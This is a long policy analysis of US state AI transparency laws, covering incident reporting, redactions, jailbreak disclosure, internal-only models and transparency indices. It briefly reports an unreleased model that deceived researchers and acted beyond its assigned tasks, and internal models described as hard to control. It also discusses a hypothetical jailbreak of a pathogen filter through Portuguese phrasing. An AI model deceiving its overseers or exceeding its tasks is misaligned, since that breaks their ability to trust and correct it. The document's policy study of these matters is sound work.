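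A safe harbour could follow the model of American aviation. Pilots who report an unintentional violation to a NASA programme within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, though the protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. A similar rule for AI could stop officials from fining Corbel based on a prompt and complete near-miss report. They could still act on other evidence, or if Corbel failed to make a promised fix. The rule shouldn't prevent victims from suing. Companies would therefore still have some reason to be guarded in their reports, since the safe harbour would cover only state penalties and Bot Mutiny's list of developments involving OpenAI's agents already includes a Hugging Face lawsuit.

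The hardest objection to answer is that a duty to report incidents discourages companies from looking for them. A company with excellent monitoring might report 200 near misses and look less safe than a careless rival that reports five. Suppose each report costs Corbel $300,000 in staff time, legal fees and lost business. If Corbel doesn't look, there is a 10% chance that outsiders discover the incident and the state fines it $1 million. That is an expected cost of $100,000, which is $200,000 less than the cost of reporting.

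A safe harbour that cut the cost of a report to $50,000 would make it cheaper for a company to look for incidents than to stay ignorant of them, but only if ignorance could lead to a fine. Under California's current wording it probably couldn't, because the duty to report starts when the company discovers the incident. New York's and Illinois's "reasonable belief" standard stops a company from ignoring evidence it already has, but doesn't require it to collect any. A near-miss rule therefore also needs a duty to monitor. OpenAI has proposed such a duty, and GovAI's recommendation on preserving data would make it easier to enforce. Officials could also withdraw the safe harbour for any incident that outsiders find first, which would give companies a reason to find incidents quickly.

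## What companies may keep from the public

Normally only officials see an incident report, even a candid one. The state laws also let companies remove material from the documents they publish, and do not require companies to report publicly on models they keep in-house.

### Redactions

Corbel may redact its safety framework or transparency report where "necessary" to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. These grounds come from the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025). The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's Act use almost the same wording.

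A company may not redact information just because it is embarrassing or could lead to a lawsuit. If a new training method made Corbel's model more deceptive, the method may well be a trade secret, but Corbel would struggle to argue that the deception is a trade secret too. However, no official has to approve redactions in advance, so Corbel decides which ones are necessary and has to defend its decision only if someone challenges it.

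Corbel must describe "the character and justification" of each redaction in the published version. It could write, for example, that it removed two paragraphs on how its pathogen filter works because they would help people get past it. It can say less if the description would reveal the information it is trying to protect.

Corbel must also keep the unredacted information for five years, but the law sets no start date for that period. If it runs from publication, Corbel could delete this information while people are still using the model. Illinois avoids this problem for audit reports, which companies must keep while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards. None of the three states requires a company to restore redacted text once the reason for removing it no longer applies.

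These rules apply only to redactions, and a company can leave information out of a summary without redacting anything. Suppose Corbel found that its filter stops 99% of attempts in English but only 60% in Portuguese. If it puts both figures in its report and blacks out the second, it must explain why. If it writes only that the filter "performed well in testing", it arguably doesn't have to explain the omission or keep the figure. The main constraint is a ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Corbel could argue that its statement was reasonable because most of its users write in English.

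### Filings that stay with officials

Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. They must do so every three months unless they tell the office in writing that they will follow another reasonable schedule. In New York, officials have to agree to a different schedule. Companies file the California summaries through a portal linked from the office's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Companies and the public can also use the portal to report critical safety incidents.

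An earlier version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish their assessments of internal use. According to the California State Assembly analysis of September 2025, legislators removed that requirement and made summaries of the assessments confidential. People can't get the summaries or the incident reports through California's Public Records Act. The Legislature reasoned that releasing such documents could endanger the public or make an incident harder to deal with.

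That is surely true of some filings, but the exemption covers every filing in full. Releasing a sentence such as "We assessed one model this quarter and it stayed below all our thresholds" would endanger nobody. The Legislature could have let the office remove only the dangerous parts of the summaries and release the rest, as it did for the documents companies publish themselves. Corbel can still publish its own summary, because the exemption applies only to the state's copy.

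SB 53 also leaves it unclear which other parts of government may see the summaries. It lets officials send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but the clause doesn't mention internal-use summaries. New York's equivalent clause covers both kinds of document. If Corbel's summary described a problem with pathogens, New York's office could clearly send it to health officials, while California's would first need legal advice.

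Officials also have little basis for checking what a company tells them in its internal-use summaries, because the law doesn't list what a summary must contain or give the office a right to the results behind it.

The public will get some information through yearly reports by the states. From 1 January 2027, California's office must send the Legislature and the Governor an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. New York's reports start in January 2028, and Illinois's first is due by January 2029. Reports in those two states must also include any recommended changes to the law and anything else officials consider relevant to the safety of frontier models. None of the laws expressly requires the office to publish its report, but reports sent to legislators are unlikely to stay private.

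California's first report may contain very little. State officials decided that the Hugging Face intrusion fell below the reporting threshold, so the report could leave out the best-known incident of 2026. If there were only two incidents in a year, the office might give only the total to protect anonymity, because readers could probably match a breakdown by type and month to news stories. The report also doesn't have to cover the internal-use summaries or include the number of companies that filed one.

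### A safeguard weakness that is still open

Suppose one of Corbel's testers finds a way of phrasing questions in Portuguese that gets past the pathogen filter in 40% of attempts, and Corbel doesn't yet know how to stop it. Public safety would clearly justify keeping the phrasing secret, but it is less clear whether Corbel should also hide that the weakness exists.

The argument for withholding these details is that publishing the phrasing would give attackers most of what they need, and even naming the language would save them from testing other languages. Most readers could do little with the information, since only Corbel can repair the filter.

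But some readers could act on it. A Brazilian university that offers Corbel's model to its students could block questions about pathogens until Corbel fixes the weakness. A rival developer could check whether the same phrasing works on its own model. Some attackers may already know about the weakness, in which case Corbel would be withholding the information only from the people who need protection. Staying silent also lets Corbel put off an expensive repair.

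Keeping a weakness secret can help while a company repairs it quickly, but secrecy is a poor substitute for the repair because attackers are more likely to have found the weakness themselves as time passes. If there is a 5% chance each week that an attacker finds it independently, the chance that at least one has found it is about 19% after four weeks (1 − 0.95^4), 49% after 13 weeks and 93% after a year.

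### Coordinated disclosure

Software security has a standard compromise called *coordinated disclosure*. Whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, allows a fixed period for repairs, and then publishes. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline gives the maker a reason to start work. In 2025 the team began a trial in which, within about a week of reporting a flaw, it announces the affected product and the deadline but no technical details.

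This suits hosted AI models better than ordinary software in one respect. People leave software updates uninstalled for months or years, so publishing a flaw can put them at risk even after the maker has fixed it. Corbel can change its filter for every user at once.

A jailbreak is usually harder to repair than a software flaw, though. A programmer can often correct the faulty code, but a jailbreak depends on how a model responds to a huge range of phrasings, and training it to refuse one may leave similar ones working. If Corbel reduced the success rate from 40% to 2%, someone who made 50 independent attempts would still have about a 64% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98^50). Corbel therefore needs to decide in advance what counts as a repair and what to do if the repair isn't ready by the deadline. For example, it could block all detailed questions about pathogens in Portuguese,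 which would protect the public but inconvenience Brazilian biologists.

The same phrasing may also work on other companies' models, since developers train on similar text in similar ways. Each company Corbel warns makes a leak more likely, and a deadline set for the fastest company may expose customers of slower ones. Processor makers had this problem with Meltdown and Spectre, flaws that affected chips from several manufacturers. Researchers reported them privately in mid-2017 and the companies planned a joint announcement for 9 January 2018, but the news came out six days early. Updates could only reduce the danger from Spectre, as can happen with repairs to AI models.

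Coordinated disclosure works worst for models that anyone can download. The developer can release a safer version but can't fix the copies people already have, however long the repair period. The developer should assume that attackers will eventually find the weakness in a safeguard, and decide before release whether the model would be acceptable without it.

For its hosted model, Corbel could warn officials, affected rivals and business customers immediately, and announce within a week that it is repairing a weakness in its biological safeguards. After 90 days it could publish the language involved, the success rates before and after the repair, and how it measured them. It should keep the phrasing private while close variants still work. The state laws don't require any of this unless the weakness leads to a critical safety incident.

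### Models that are never released

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have models far more powerful than any they have released. More than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Axios that the models had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Staff are debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and some want to stop training new ones.

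Keeping a model internal would remove the only document about it that California requires a company to publish.

| Duty in California | Does it cover a model used only internally? | Who sees the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework (large developers) | Yes | The public |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (large developers) | Yes | State officials |
| Critical safety incident reports | Yes | State officials, with anonymised information in a yearly report |
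| Transparency report | No, it is due at release | The public |

A company's safety framework describes its general approach, so someone could read all of Corbel's framework without learning that Corbel has a much stronger model than the one it sells.

In September, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. The model tried to deceive researchers during internal testing and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal story.

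Shelving the model was the kind of decision a safety framework should produce. But SB 53 would have required a transparency report only if the model had passed, which skews the public record toward models that were good enough to release. If companies test ten models and shelve three, the required reports cover only the other seven. A researcher who used those reports to estimate how often training produces an unacceptable model would get zero out of seven, when the true figure is three out of ten.

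Companies can also make money from a model without releasing it. Mills writes that some people want the most capable models to stay inside the companies, with outsiders getting access through products for business, science and mathematics. If Corbel's customers could use the model through such a product, Corbel would probably have to publish a transparency report, because that would count as deployment. But if Corbel's own staff used the model to design enzymes and the company sold only the enzymes, it would not have to publish a report, because nobody else would have access to the model.

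A company that doesn't want rivals to know how far ahead it is has a good reason to keep its training methods secret, but a weaker reason to hide that an internal model exists. Companies often reveal such models themselves, as Anthropic did when one of its mathematicians used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI's August 2026 announcement about the cyber capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, shows that a company can warn the public about an internal model without explaining how to build one.

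An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". If so, lawmakers have good reason to require a short public report soon after a company starts using a frontier model extensively. The report could state which of the company's danger thresholds the model has reached and how the company has limited the model's use. It might attract thieves to the model's weights, but anyone able to steal them probably already assumes that the leading companies have valuable models.

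### When a redaction is justified

A redaction is easier to defend if readers can still tell what the company tested, whether the model or safeguard passed, and who saw the rest. "We tested our biological safeguards extensively and have withheld the details for public safety" gives a legal ground but leaves readers unable to answer any of these questions properly. Corbel could protect the same secrets and write:

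> We tested whether users could get past our pathogen filter in 12 languages. Our standard is to stop 99% of attempts in each language, and the filter fell short in at least one. Until we fix the filter, we are blocking all detailed questions about pathogens in all 12. We are withholding the languages, methods and success rates because they would help attackers, and we will review this decision on 1 December. The EU's AI Office and an outside testing firm have the full results.

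Attackers would learn that the filter has a weakness but not where it is, and the block would protect users in the meantime. Readers would learn that the filter had failed Corbel's own standard. Naming the recipients makes the last sentence riskier to fake, since the AI Office would know if it had received nothing. If nobody outside Corbel has seen the results, Corbel should say so instead, so that readers know they are relying on its word.

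Companies can usually protect trade secrets and still meet this test, because readers can understand that a model failed an evaluation without knowing how Corbel trained it. But Corbel would not meet the test if it left out the 99% pass mark, because a statement that the filter had passed would then mean only that Corbel was satisfied with it.

Sometimes even the result is dangerous to publish, for instance if Corbel can neither fix the weakness nor block the affected questions. Corbel could then delay publication for a fixed period, such as 90 days, and announce the end date at the start. If it set no end date, the state laws would let it withhold the result indefinitely.

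## What the published reports contain

Several research groups have measured how much companies publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the average score was 41 out of 100. A *foundation model* is a large model that people can adapt to many uses, so the index includes some models far weaker than those the state laws cover.

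### One hundred questions

Thirty-four of the questions are about what went into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 are about the model itself, including its tests and release, and 36 are about how people use it and the effects of that use. Each question is worth one point.

The researchers asked 23 companies to each write a report answering the questions, and seven did. Of the others, one replied that it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another that its staff were too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six important companies that had not written their own, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, using documents those companies had already published.

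Two researchers then scored every answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the rest by discussion. Companies could respond to their draft scores by correcting or adding to their disclosures, and the average score rose by nearly ten points during this stage. A score therefore depends partly on how much effort a company's staff put into the exercise.

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions. xAI and Midjourney, which makes an image generator, tied for last with 14. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning an average of 15% of the available points. The next lowest averages were for how people use the models (25%), computing power (26%) and the models' effects on the economy and society (29%).

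Only 14 of the 100 questions deal with a model's capabilities, its risks and the safeguards built into it. Converting the published percentages back into points gives a rather different picture of the companies:

| Company | All 100 questions | The 14 on capabilities, risks and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 12 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 8 |
| Google | 41 | 4 |
| Amazon | 39 | 7 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 8 |
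| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 2 |
| xAI | 14 | 1 |

OpenAI has twice as many points as Google on these questions, though its total score is lower. IBM's lead also matters less to a reader worried about severe harm. The company estimated that one version of its Granite model cost about $10 million to build, which is little by frontier standards, so IBM presumably had few dangerous abilities to report.

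Twelve of the 13 companies published capability test results, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts needed to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much of its test material also appeared in its training data, which matters because a model can answer correctly by reproducing memorized answers. Four companies (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Three (Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) published evidence of how well their safeguards worked.

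### What a point is worth

A point in the index means that a company disclosed something. The researchers did not test whether it was true, and some of the disclosures that earned points aren't very informative. Google, for example, got credit for describing the stages of a model's release in a passage that begins "As appropriate" and explains that the process "may start with testing internally", which would fit almost any product release. A company can also earn a point by stating that it lacks a piece of information, such as the energy used in training, and naming the supplier that has it. This is fair to the company, but readers still don't get the information.

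Wan and colleagues made some questions stricter. In earlier editions, a company could get credit for describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation". To get credit now, it has to list the abilities it deliberately improved in the later stages of training.

The index is least useful on limitations. Earlier editions scored them separately, but the 2025 edition combines them with risks and trustworthiness. A company could publish excellent biological risk tests and nothing about how often its model misreads a dosage table, and readers couldn't tell from the score that anything was missing. The index gives more attention to user circumvention, with questions about bug bounties, misuse incidents and how often the company enforces its usage rules. None of the 100 questions is specifically about models that evade their developer's controls.

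### Did companies become less open?

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 has been reversed, but the 17-point fall probably exaggerates the change. For the 2025 edition they wrote 55 new questions, adapted 36 old ones and kept only nine unchanged. They also scored four companies for the first time, which averaged less than 22 points. The average for the nine companies in both the 2024 and 2025 editions fell by only about six points, from 55 to 49, and harder questions could account for much of that.

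Some companies, however, disclosed less than before. AI21 Labs published its training computation, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but left out all three in 2025. Participation also fell. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write a report, down from 74% a year earlier. That drop alone could lower scores, because many companies used their 2024 reports to disclose information for the first time.

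### Grades from a panel of experts

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and relies on expert judgment instead of yes-or-no questions. The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 and organised it under 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies from A+ to F in the areas they knew, weighing the indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged their grades.

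Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each. Meta got a D+, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Risk assessment, the area most relevant to system cards, covers tests of dangerous capabilities, elicitation, studies of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing and bug bounties. The top three companies all got a C+ in this area, and four of the other six failed.

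Small differences between the grades mean little. OpenAI dropped from a C+ in the previous edition to a C with a score of 2.28, though 2.3 would apparently have kept it at a C+. If five experts had graded each area, one of them could have closed that gap by marking OpenAI one step higher in two areas.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also has trouble telling poor practice from poor disclosure. Suppose Corbel, the imaginary developer, ran a careful study of whether its model helps novices in a laboratory and kept the results private. Corbel would look to the panel much like a company that had run no study. A survey on unpublished practices helped a little, but only five of the nine companies answered it, and the institute couldn't check those answers either.

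The grades for "information sharing" are a poor guide to how well companies report. The ten indicators include whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. Anthropic's B+ therefore doesn't show that its system cards are good, and a company with excellent system cards could lose marks for not endorsing the statement.

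*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025 by an Oxford research group, compares a draft of the Code with companies' public documents. For most of the draft's safety measures, the researchers found relevant passages from at least five companies. This was useful to officials who wanted to know whether the draft included anything unprecedented. But the researchers counted passages that only promised a measure, so the comparison can't show how often companies carried the measures out. They also warned against treating it as a measure of legal compliance.

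### Four companies compared

The index covers flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as well as DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. Reed and colleagues, who worked with the STREAM reporting standard, assessed the chemistry and biology tests in reports on the same three American model families. The table combines the two studies, both of 2025 documents, and adds the companies' 2026 grades for risk assessment.

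| Question | Anthropic (Claude 4) | OpenAI (o3) | Google (Gemini 2.5) | DeepSeek (R1) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests published by release day? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Wan and colleagues |
| Risk tests published by release day? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wan and colleagues |
| Outside risk testers named? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wan and colleagues |
| Effectiveness of safeguards measured? | Yes | Yes | No | No | Wan and colleagues |
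| Known limitations quantified? | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Not scored separately | Wan and colleagues |
| Overlap between training and test material disclosed? | No | No | No | No | Wan and colleagues |
| Code and prompts released for repeating capability tests? | No | No | No | No | Wan and colleagues |
| Elicitation described in full? | No | No | No | Not assessed | Reed and colleagues |
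| Results that would have changed the conclusion stated? | No | No | No | Not assessed | Reed and colleagues |
| Company's grade for risk assessment, 2026 | C+ | C+ | C+ | F | Future of Life Institute |

Anthropic and OpenAI look almost identical in these rows, and they are also similar across the whole index. They got the same mark on 85 of its 100 questions, and there were only two on which OpenAI earned a point and Anthropic did not.

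A "yes" in the table can also mean that a company disclosed fairly little. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both published risk tests on time, but even their best-reported tests met only about half of the STREAM criteria.

Google's 2025 answers match DeepSeek's on every question that Wan and colleagues scored in the table, but outsiders can run the missing risk tests on R1 themselves, whereas they could test Gemini only on Google's conditions. DeepSeek can't recall R1 if those tests find something alarming, so developers of downloadable models have more reason than other developers to publish risk tests by release day. Yet Alibaba, whose flagship model was also downloadable, earned no points for disclosures about risks or built-in safeguards.

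Some of the 2026 documents discussed earlier answer these questions better. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra states several of its thresholds, though it is still vague about elicitation, and Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5.1 gives a failure rate from real use for a limitation. Among Chinese companies with downloadable models, Moonshot published hacking scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whereas DeepSeek had published no risk tests when it released R1.

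Google seems to have improved too, since its 2026 risk assessment grade from the panel matches Anthropic's and OpenAI's. But that grade reflects both how well a company tests and how much it publishes, so Google could have caught up on either.

### Late and missing reports

Several reports in 2025 came late or not at all. Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March, calling it an experimental release, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its model card about six weeks later.

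No American state law required these reports at the time, though all three companies had signed the Seoul commitments. SB 53 would now prohibit delays like Google's and xAI's for any model above its computing threshold. Google probably couldn't avoid the requirement by calling Gemini "experimental", because people were using it for ordinary work, not mainly to evaluate it. xAI would have had to publish on the day customers got access. OpenAI's reason could still be valid for a model below the threshold.

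Even a short delay in publishing a report matters to readers, because customers decide whether to build on a model in its first weeks, and journalists write about it then. Before xAI published its model card for Grok 4, a business could have put the model into its products without seeing any risk test results from the company.

### Since the laws took effect

The transparency index can't show whether SB 53 has changed what companies publish, because Wan and colleagues scored models that were flagships in May 2025, more than seven months before the law applied. They also doubt that the EU's Code had affected how much companies disclosed, since the Code came out partway through their work. Companies that signed the Code scored 11 points higher on average than those that hadn't, but this is weak evidence that signing makes companies more open. The gap shrinks to about four points without IBM,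 one of the eight signatories (counting xAI's partial signature).

The panel's grades come closer to a before-and-after comparison, because the previous edition appeared in late 2025. Among the eight companies in both editions, one grade rose, four fell and three stayed the same. These results don't suggest that the law brought a general improvement, but reporting may still have improved. The overall grades also reflect matters such as military contracts and research on long-term risks, and the institute added two indicators and a new panel member between editions.

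The evidence of change is better for the safety frameworks. The institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller versions as American and European deadlines approached. Some still lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who makes the final decision. The panel's evidence showed no procedure at xAI connecting a breached threshold to the decision to release a model.

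The longer frameworks also had weaker commitments to pause. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had each weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold, in some cases by making the pause depend on what competitors do. An index that counted only the topics a framework covers would have scored these revisions as progress. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents the institute's findings as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have a lasting replacement. That seems right about the pledges, and SB 53 does little to stop it because companies can still weaken their frameworks.

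The state laws also don't require companies to publish some of the information they disclose least, such as how many people use a model, what they use it for or how much computation went into training. The EU's required summary of training content should eventually improve the lowest scores in the index. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed how 13 organisations publicly document the effects of their models and found uneven progress. The nonprofit argues that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure, which can't create public trust on its own.

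The state laws should have their most visible effect on the publication of risk tests. Nine companies in the 2025 index, including Google, Meta and xAI, did not publish such tests at release. If the next edition keeps that question, more companies should earn the point, because California now requires large developers to publish a summary on release day. But a three-sentence summary might be enough, so researchers would also need to apply something like STREAM to the same documents to find out whether readers had learned any more about the models.

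## Why reports become formulaic, and which rules make them informative

How much readers can learn from a report about a model depends on how much less likely companies would be to publish the same words about a dangerous model. A *formulaic report* would be worded much the same whatever the facts, so it should barely change what readers believe about the model.

### How far a statement should move a reader

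Suppose one frontier model in ten is dangerous, and a reader knows nothing else about the model that Corbel, the imaginary developer, has just released. Corbel's report contains a stock assurance: "We take safety seriously and tested this model extensively." Companies publish a sentence like this about 95% of safe models and 90% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, that makes 855 safe ones and 90 dangerous ones. The chance that Corbel's model is dangerous, given the sentence, is:

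90 ÷ (90 + 855) ≈ 9.5%

The reader started at 10%, so the sentence was nearly worthless, even if it was true of every model.

Now suppose Corbel instead reports that the model passed a particular test, which 90% of safe models pass but only 20% of dangerous ones. Out of 1,000 models, 810 safe ones and 20 dangerous ones would pass:

20 ÷ (20 + 810) ≈ 2.4%

The closer the ratio between the two rates is to 1, the less a reader learns. Statisticians call this the likelihood ratio, and it is about 0.95 for the assurance (90 ÷ 95) and 0.22 for the test (20 ÷ 90). Even ten assurances would lower the risk only to about 6% if they were independent, which they wouldn't be because the same lawyers would have approved them all.

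Nobody knows these rates exactly for a real test, but a good report helps readers estimate them. If Corbel's testers gave up after an afternoon, perhaps 70% of dangerous models would pass, and a pass would lower the risk only to 8%. A sentence about how long the testers worked therefore helps readers judge how much a pass lowers the risk.

A failed test can also be informative. A model that fails the better test has a 47% chance of being dangerous (80 ÷ (80 + 90)), so Corbel has an obvious reason not to mention the failure.

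### Why companies might disclose without a law

Grossman (1981) argued in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that hiding bad news shouldn't work. His example is a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who can stay silent about the number in a box but can't lie. If a box has no label, buyers should assume it is empty, because a seller with even three apples would get a better price by writing "at least three". A box labelled "at least six" must contain exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said so. Every seller with any apples therefore does best by revealing the true number.

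*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product. If buyers can tell that he is holding something back, they assume it is bad, so he tells them everything. By this reasoning, the developer with the safest model would publish its test results, the next safest would then publish to avoid being grouped with the rest, and so on down to the least safe.

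Grossman concluded that when disclosure costs nothing, people are better off without a disclosure law. He told readers to treat this conclusion with "extreme caution" because disclosure often has costs. The argument also depends on several other conditions, and frontier AI meets few of them.

Buyers must be able to verify the seller's claims. Anyone can count apples, but, as Grossman points out, patients can't check a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. Outsiders have much the same problem with a company's claim that "our safeguards performed well," and even a precise score is hard for them to check if the company keeps the test private. SB 53 does little to fix this because, as the advocacy group ARI notes, it provides no systematic way to verify compliance.

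Disclosure also has to be easy and low-risk. Putting a label on a box costs almost nothing, but testing whether a model can help someone grow a virus may take experts weeks, and publishing the details may help attackers or rivals. A company may therefore stay silent because it is careful.

Perhaps the least obvious condition is that readers must know whether the company has a test result. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models are dangerous, and half of all developers run a test that reliably identifies them. Developers whose models pass publish the result, and those whose models fail keep quiet. Readers then hear nothing about 550 models, made up of 500 that were untested and 50 that failed. About 18% of these are dangerous, so silence raises a reader's estimate of the risk from 10% to 18%, which a company might easily tolerate. If 95% of developers ran the test, silence would raise the estimate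 to 69%, and if readers knew that everyone had run it, silence would be as bad as admitting failure. A rule that only made companies state which tests they had run could therefore put a lot of pressure on them to publish the results.

Finally, buyers have to care about what the seller discloses. Grossman's customers do, because they want the apples. But a law firm that uses Corbel's model to draft contracts gets no direct benefit from the model's inability to help with pathogens, since strangers would bear most of the harm. The firm may therefore pay just as much for a model with no published risk tests.

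These conditions hold much better for ordinary abilities, because customers want them and can try the model themselves. The 2025 transparency index fits this pattern, since far more of the companies it covers published capability results than risk tests.

Milgrom also considered buyers who can take in only a few facts, in which case the seller reports the most favourable ones. Suppose Corbel runs 20 independent tests, each like the better test above, and its summary has room for three results. A dangerous model would pass three tests chosen beforehand less than 1% of the time (0.2^3), but it would pass at least three of the 20 about 79% of the time. If Corbel picks which three passes to report, the reader's estimate of the risk falls only from 10% to about 8%. Three passes on tests chosen beforehand would lower it to about 0.1%.

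Grossman suggests that a warranty can substitute for disclosure when quality is hard to verify. Corbel could promise to compensate a hospital if the model got a dose wrong in more than 1% of typed tables. A company whose model got 3% wrong would be reluctant to make that promise, so the promise is informative. Warranties could work well for everyday limitations but not for a catastrophe, because few companies could pay for the damage and many of the victims would never have been customers.

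### Where empty wording comes from

Lawyers have good reason to prefer vague sentences, because SB 53 holds large developers to their own frameworks. The promise "We will not release a model that succeeds at this task more than 2% of the time" could put Corbel in breach of the law, but "we consider a range of factors before release" almost certainly couldn't.

Long lists of warnings can also be legally useful. Since 2005, American public companies have had to describe their main risks in their annual reports. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, point out that these descriptions may count as "meaningful cautionary language" under securities law, which can protect a company that makes forecasts. A lawyer who thinks of the list as protection has a reason to add risks and little reason to remove any. Grossman similarly expected that if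 the law required sellers to disclose everything material, disappointed buyers could sue over whatever went wrong, so sellers would disclose so much in advance that buyers could no longer tell good products from bad.

A checklist makes it easy to stop writing too early. SB 53 lists ten topics for a safety framework. An employee who has written a sentence on each can reasonably feel finished, and an official who checks the framework against the same list can mark all ten as covered.

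If no regulator objected to a sentence last year, Corbel can safely reuse it, and so can its rivals. The sentence becomes common in reports on safe and dangerous models alike, which brings its likelihood ratio closer to 1. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, describe how an official at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, objected to a building-materials company's warning that economic conditions might affect the value of its pension assets. The official called the warning "too broad and generic" and asked why the risk would be unique to that business. AI reports could face the same test. If a rival could publish Corbel's paragraph after changing only the names, readers learn very little from it about Corbel's model.

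When companies set their own standards, even a test result can be uninformative. If Corbel chooses its threshold after seeing the score, it can make any model pass. A pass is then as likely for a dangerous model as for a safe one, which means the likelihood ratio is exactly 1.

Readers also can't reward a good report if they have nothing to compare it with. Suppose Corbel reports that experts needed 30 hours to get past its safeguards, while a rival reports that 2% of attempts succeeded. Nobody can tell from these figures which safeguards are stronger. The company with better safeguards therefore gains few customers by publishing its figure, and it gives critics and lawyers something precise to attack.

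### Evidence from older disclosure laws

Legislators have used disclosure rules for decades, and some scholars think the results are dismal. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, found several hundred disclosure statutes in California, Michigan and Illinois alone. They reviewed existing research on whether such rules work, using loans, consent to medical treatment and standard contracts as their main examples, and concluded that the rules generally fail to inform people or improve their decisions. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, wrote more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good".

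Their explanation is that too many things have to go right. Lawmakers must choose the right facts, companies must collect them and explain them clearly, and readers must notice, read, understand and use them. If each of those seven steps worked nine times out of ten, all seven would work less than half the time (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48).

They also argue that disclosure rules displace better regulation. California's experience doesn't fit this claim neatly, because the governor had already vetoed the stronger bill when legislators turned to disclosure.

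The criticism applies best to rules meant to help inexperienced people make unfamiliar decisions, such as choosing a mortgage. Few people will read a system card before using a chatbot, and a law that relied on them to do so would fail for the reasons Ben-Shahar and Schneider give. But officials, researchers and large customers read these reports as part of their jobs, and a survey of research on loans and surgery is weak evidence about such readers. One expert who understands a report can also warn thousands of people who never read it.

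Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil had already given a more hopeful account in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. They argued that disclosure works when people can easily use the information in a decision they already have to make, and when companies notice the change in people's choices and respond. Their best-known example is Los Angeles County, which began requiring restaurants to display letter grades for hygiene in 1998. People see the grade in the window when they are deciding where to eat, and a restaurant with a C can notice customers going elsewhere.

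Even this example is disputed. In 2003, Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated that the grades had reduced hospital admissions for food-borne illness by about 20%. Daniel Ho and colleagues re-examined the estimate with better data in 2019 and found that it didn't hold up, partly because a large salmonella outbreak had distorted the comparison. The grades did reach people when they were making a decision, but it is much less clear that they improved health.

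This account suggests writing AI disclosure rules around particular decisions. A hospital choosing a model needs error rates on medical documents before it signs a contract. An official deciding whether to investigate a company needs to know how close the model came to a threshold. The seven basic items that California requires of every frontier developer do little to help either.

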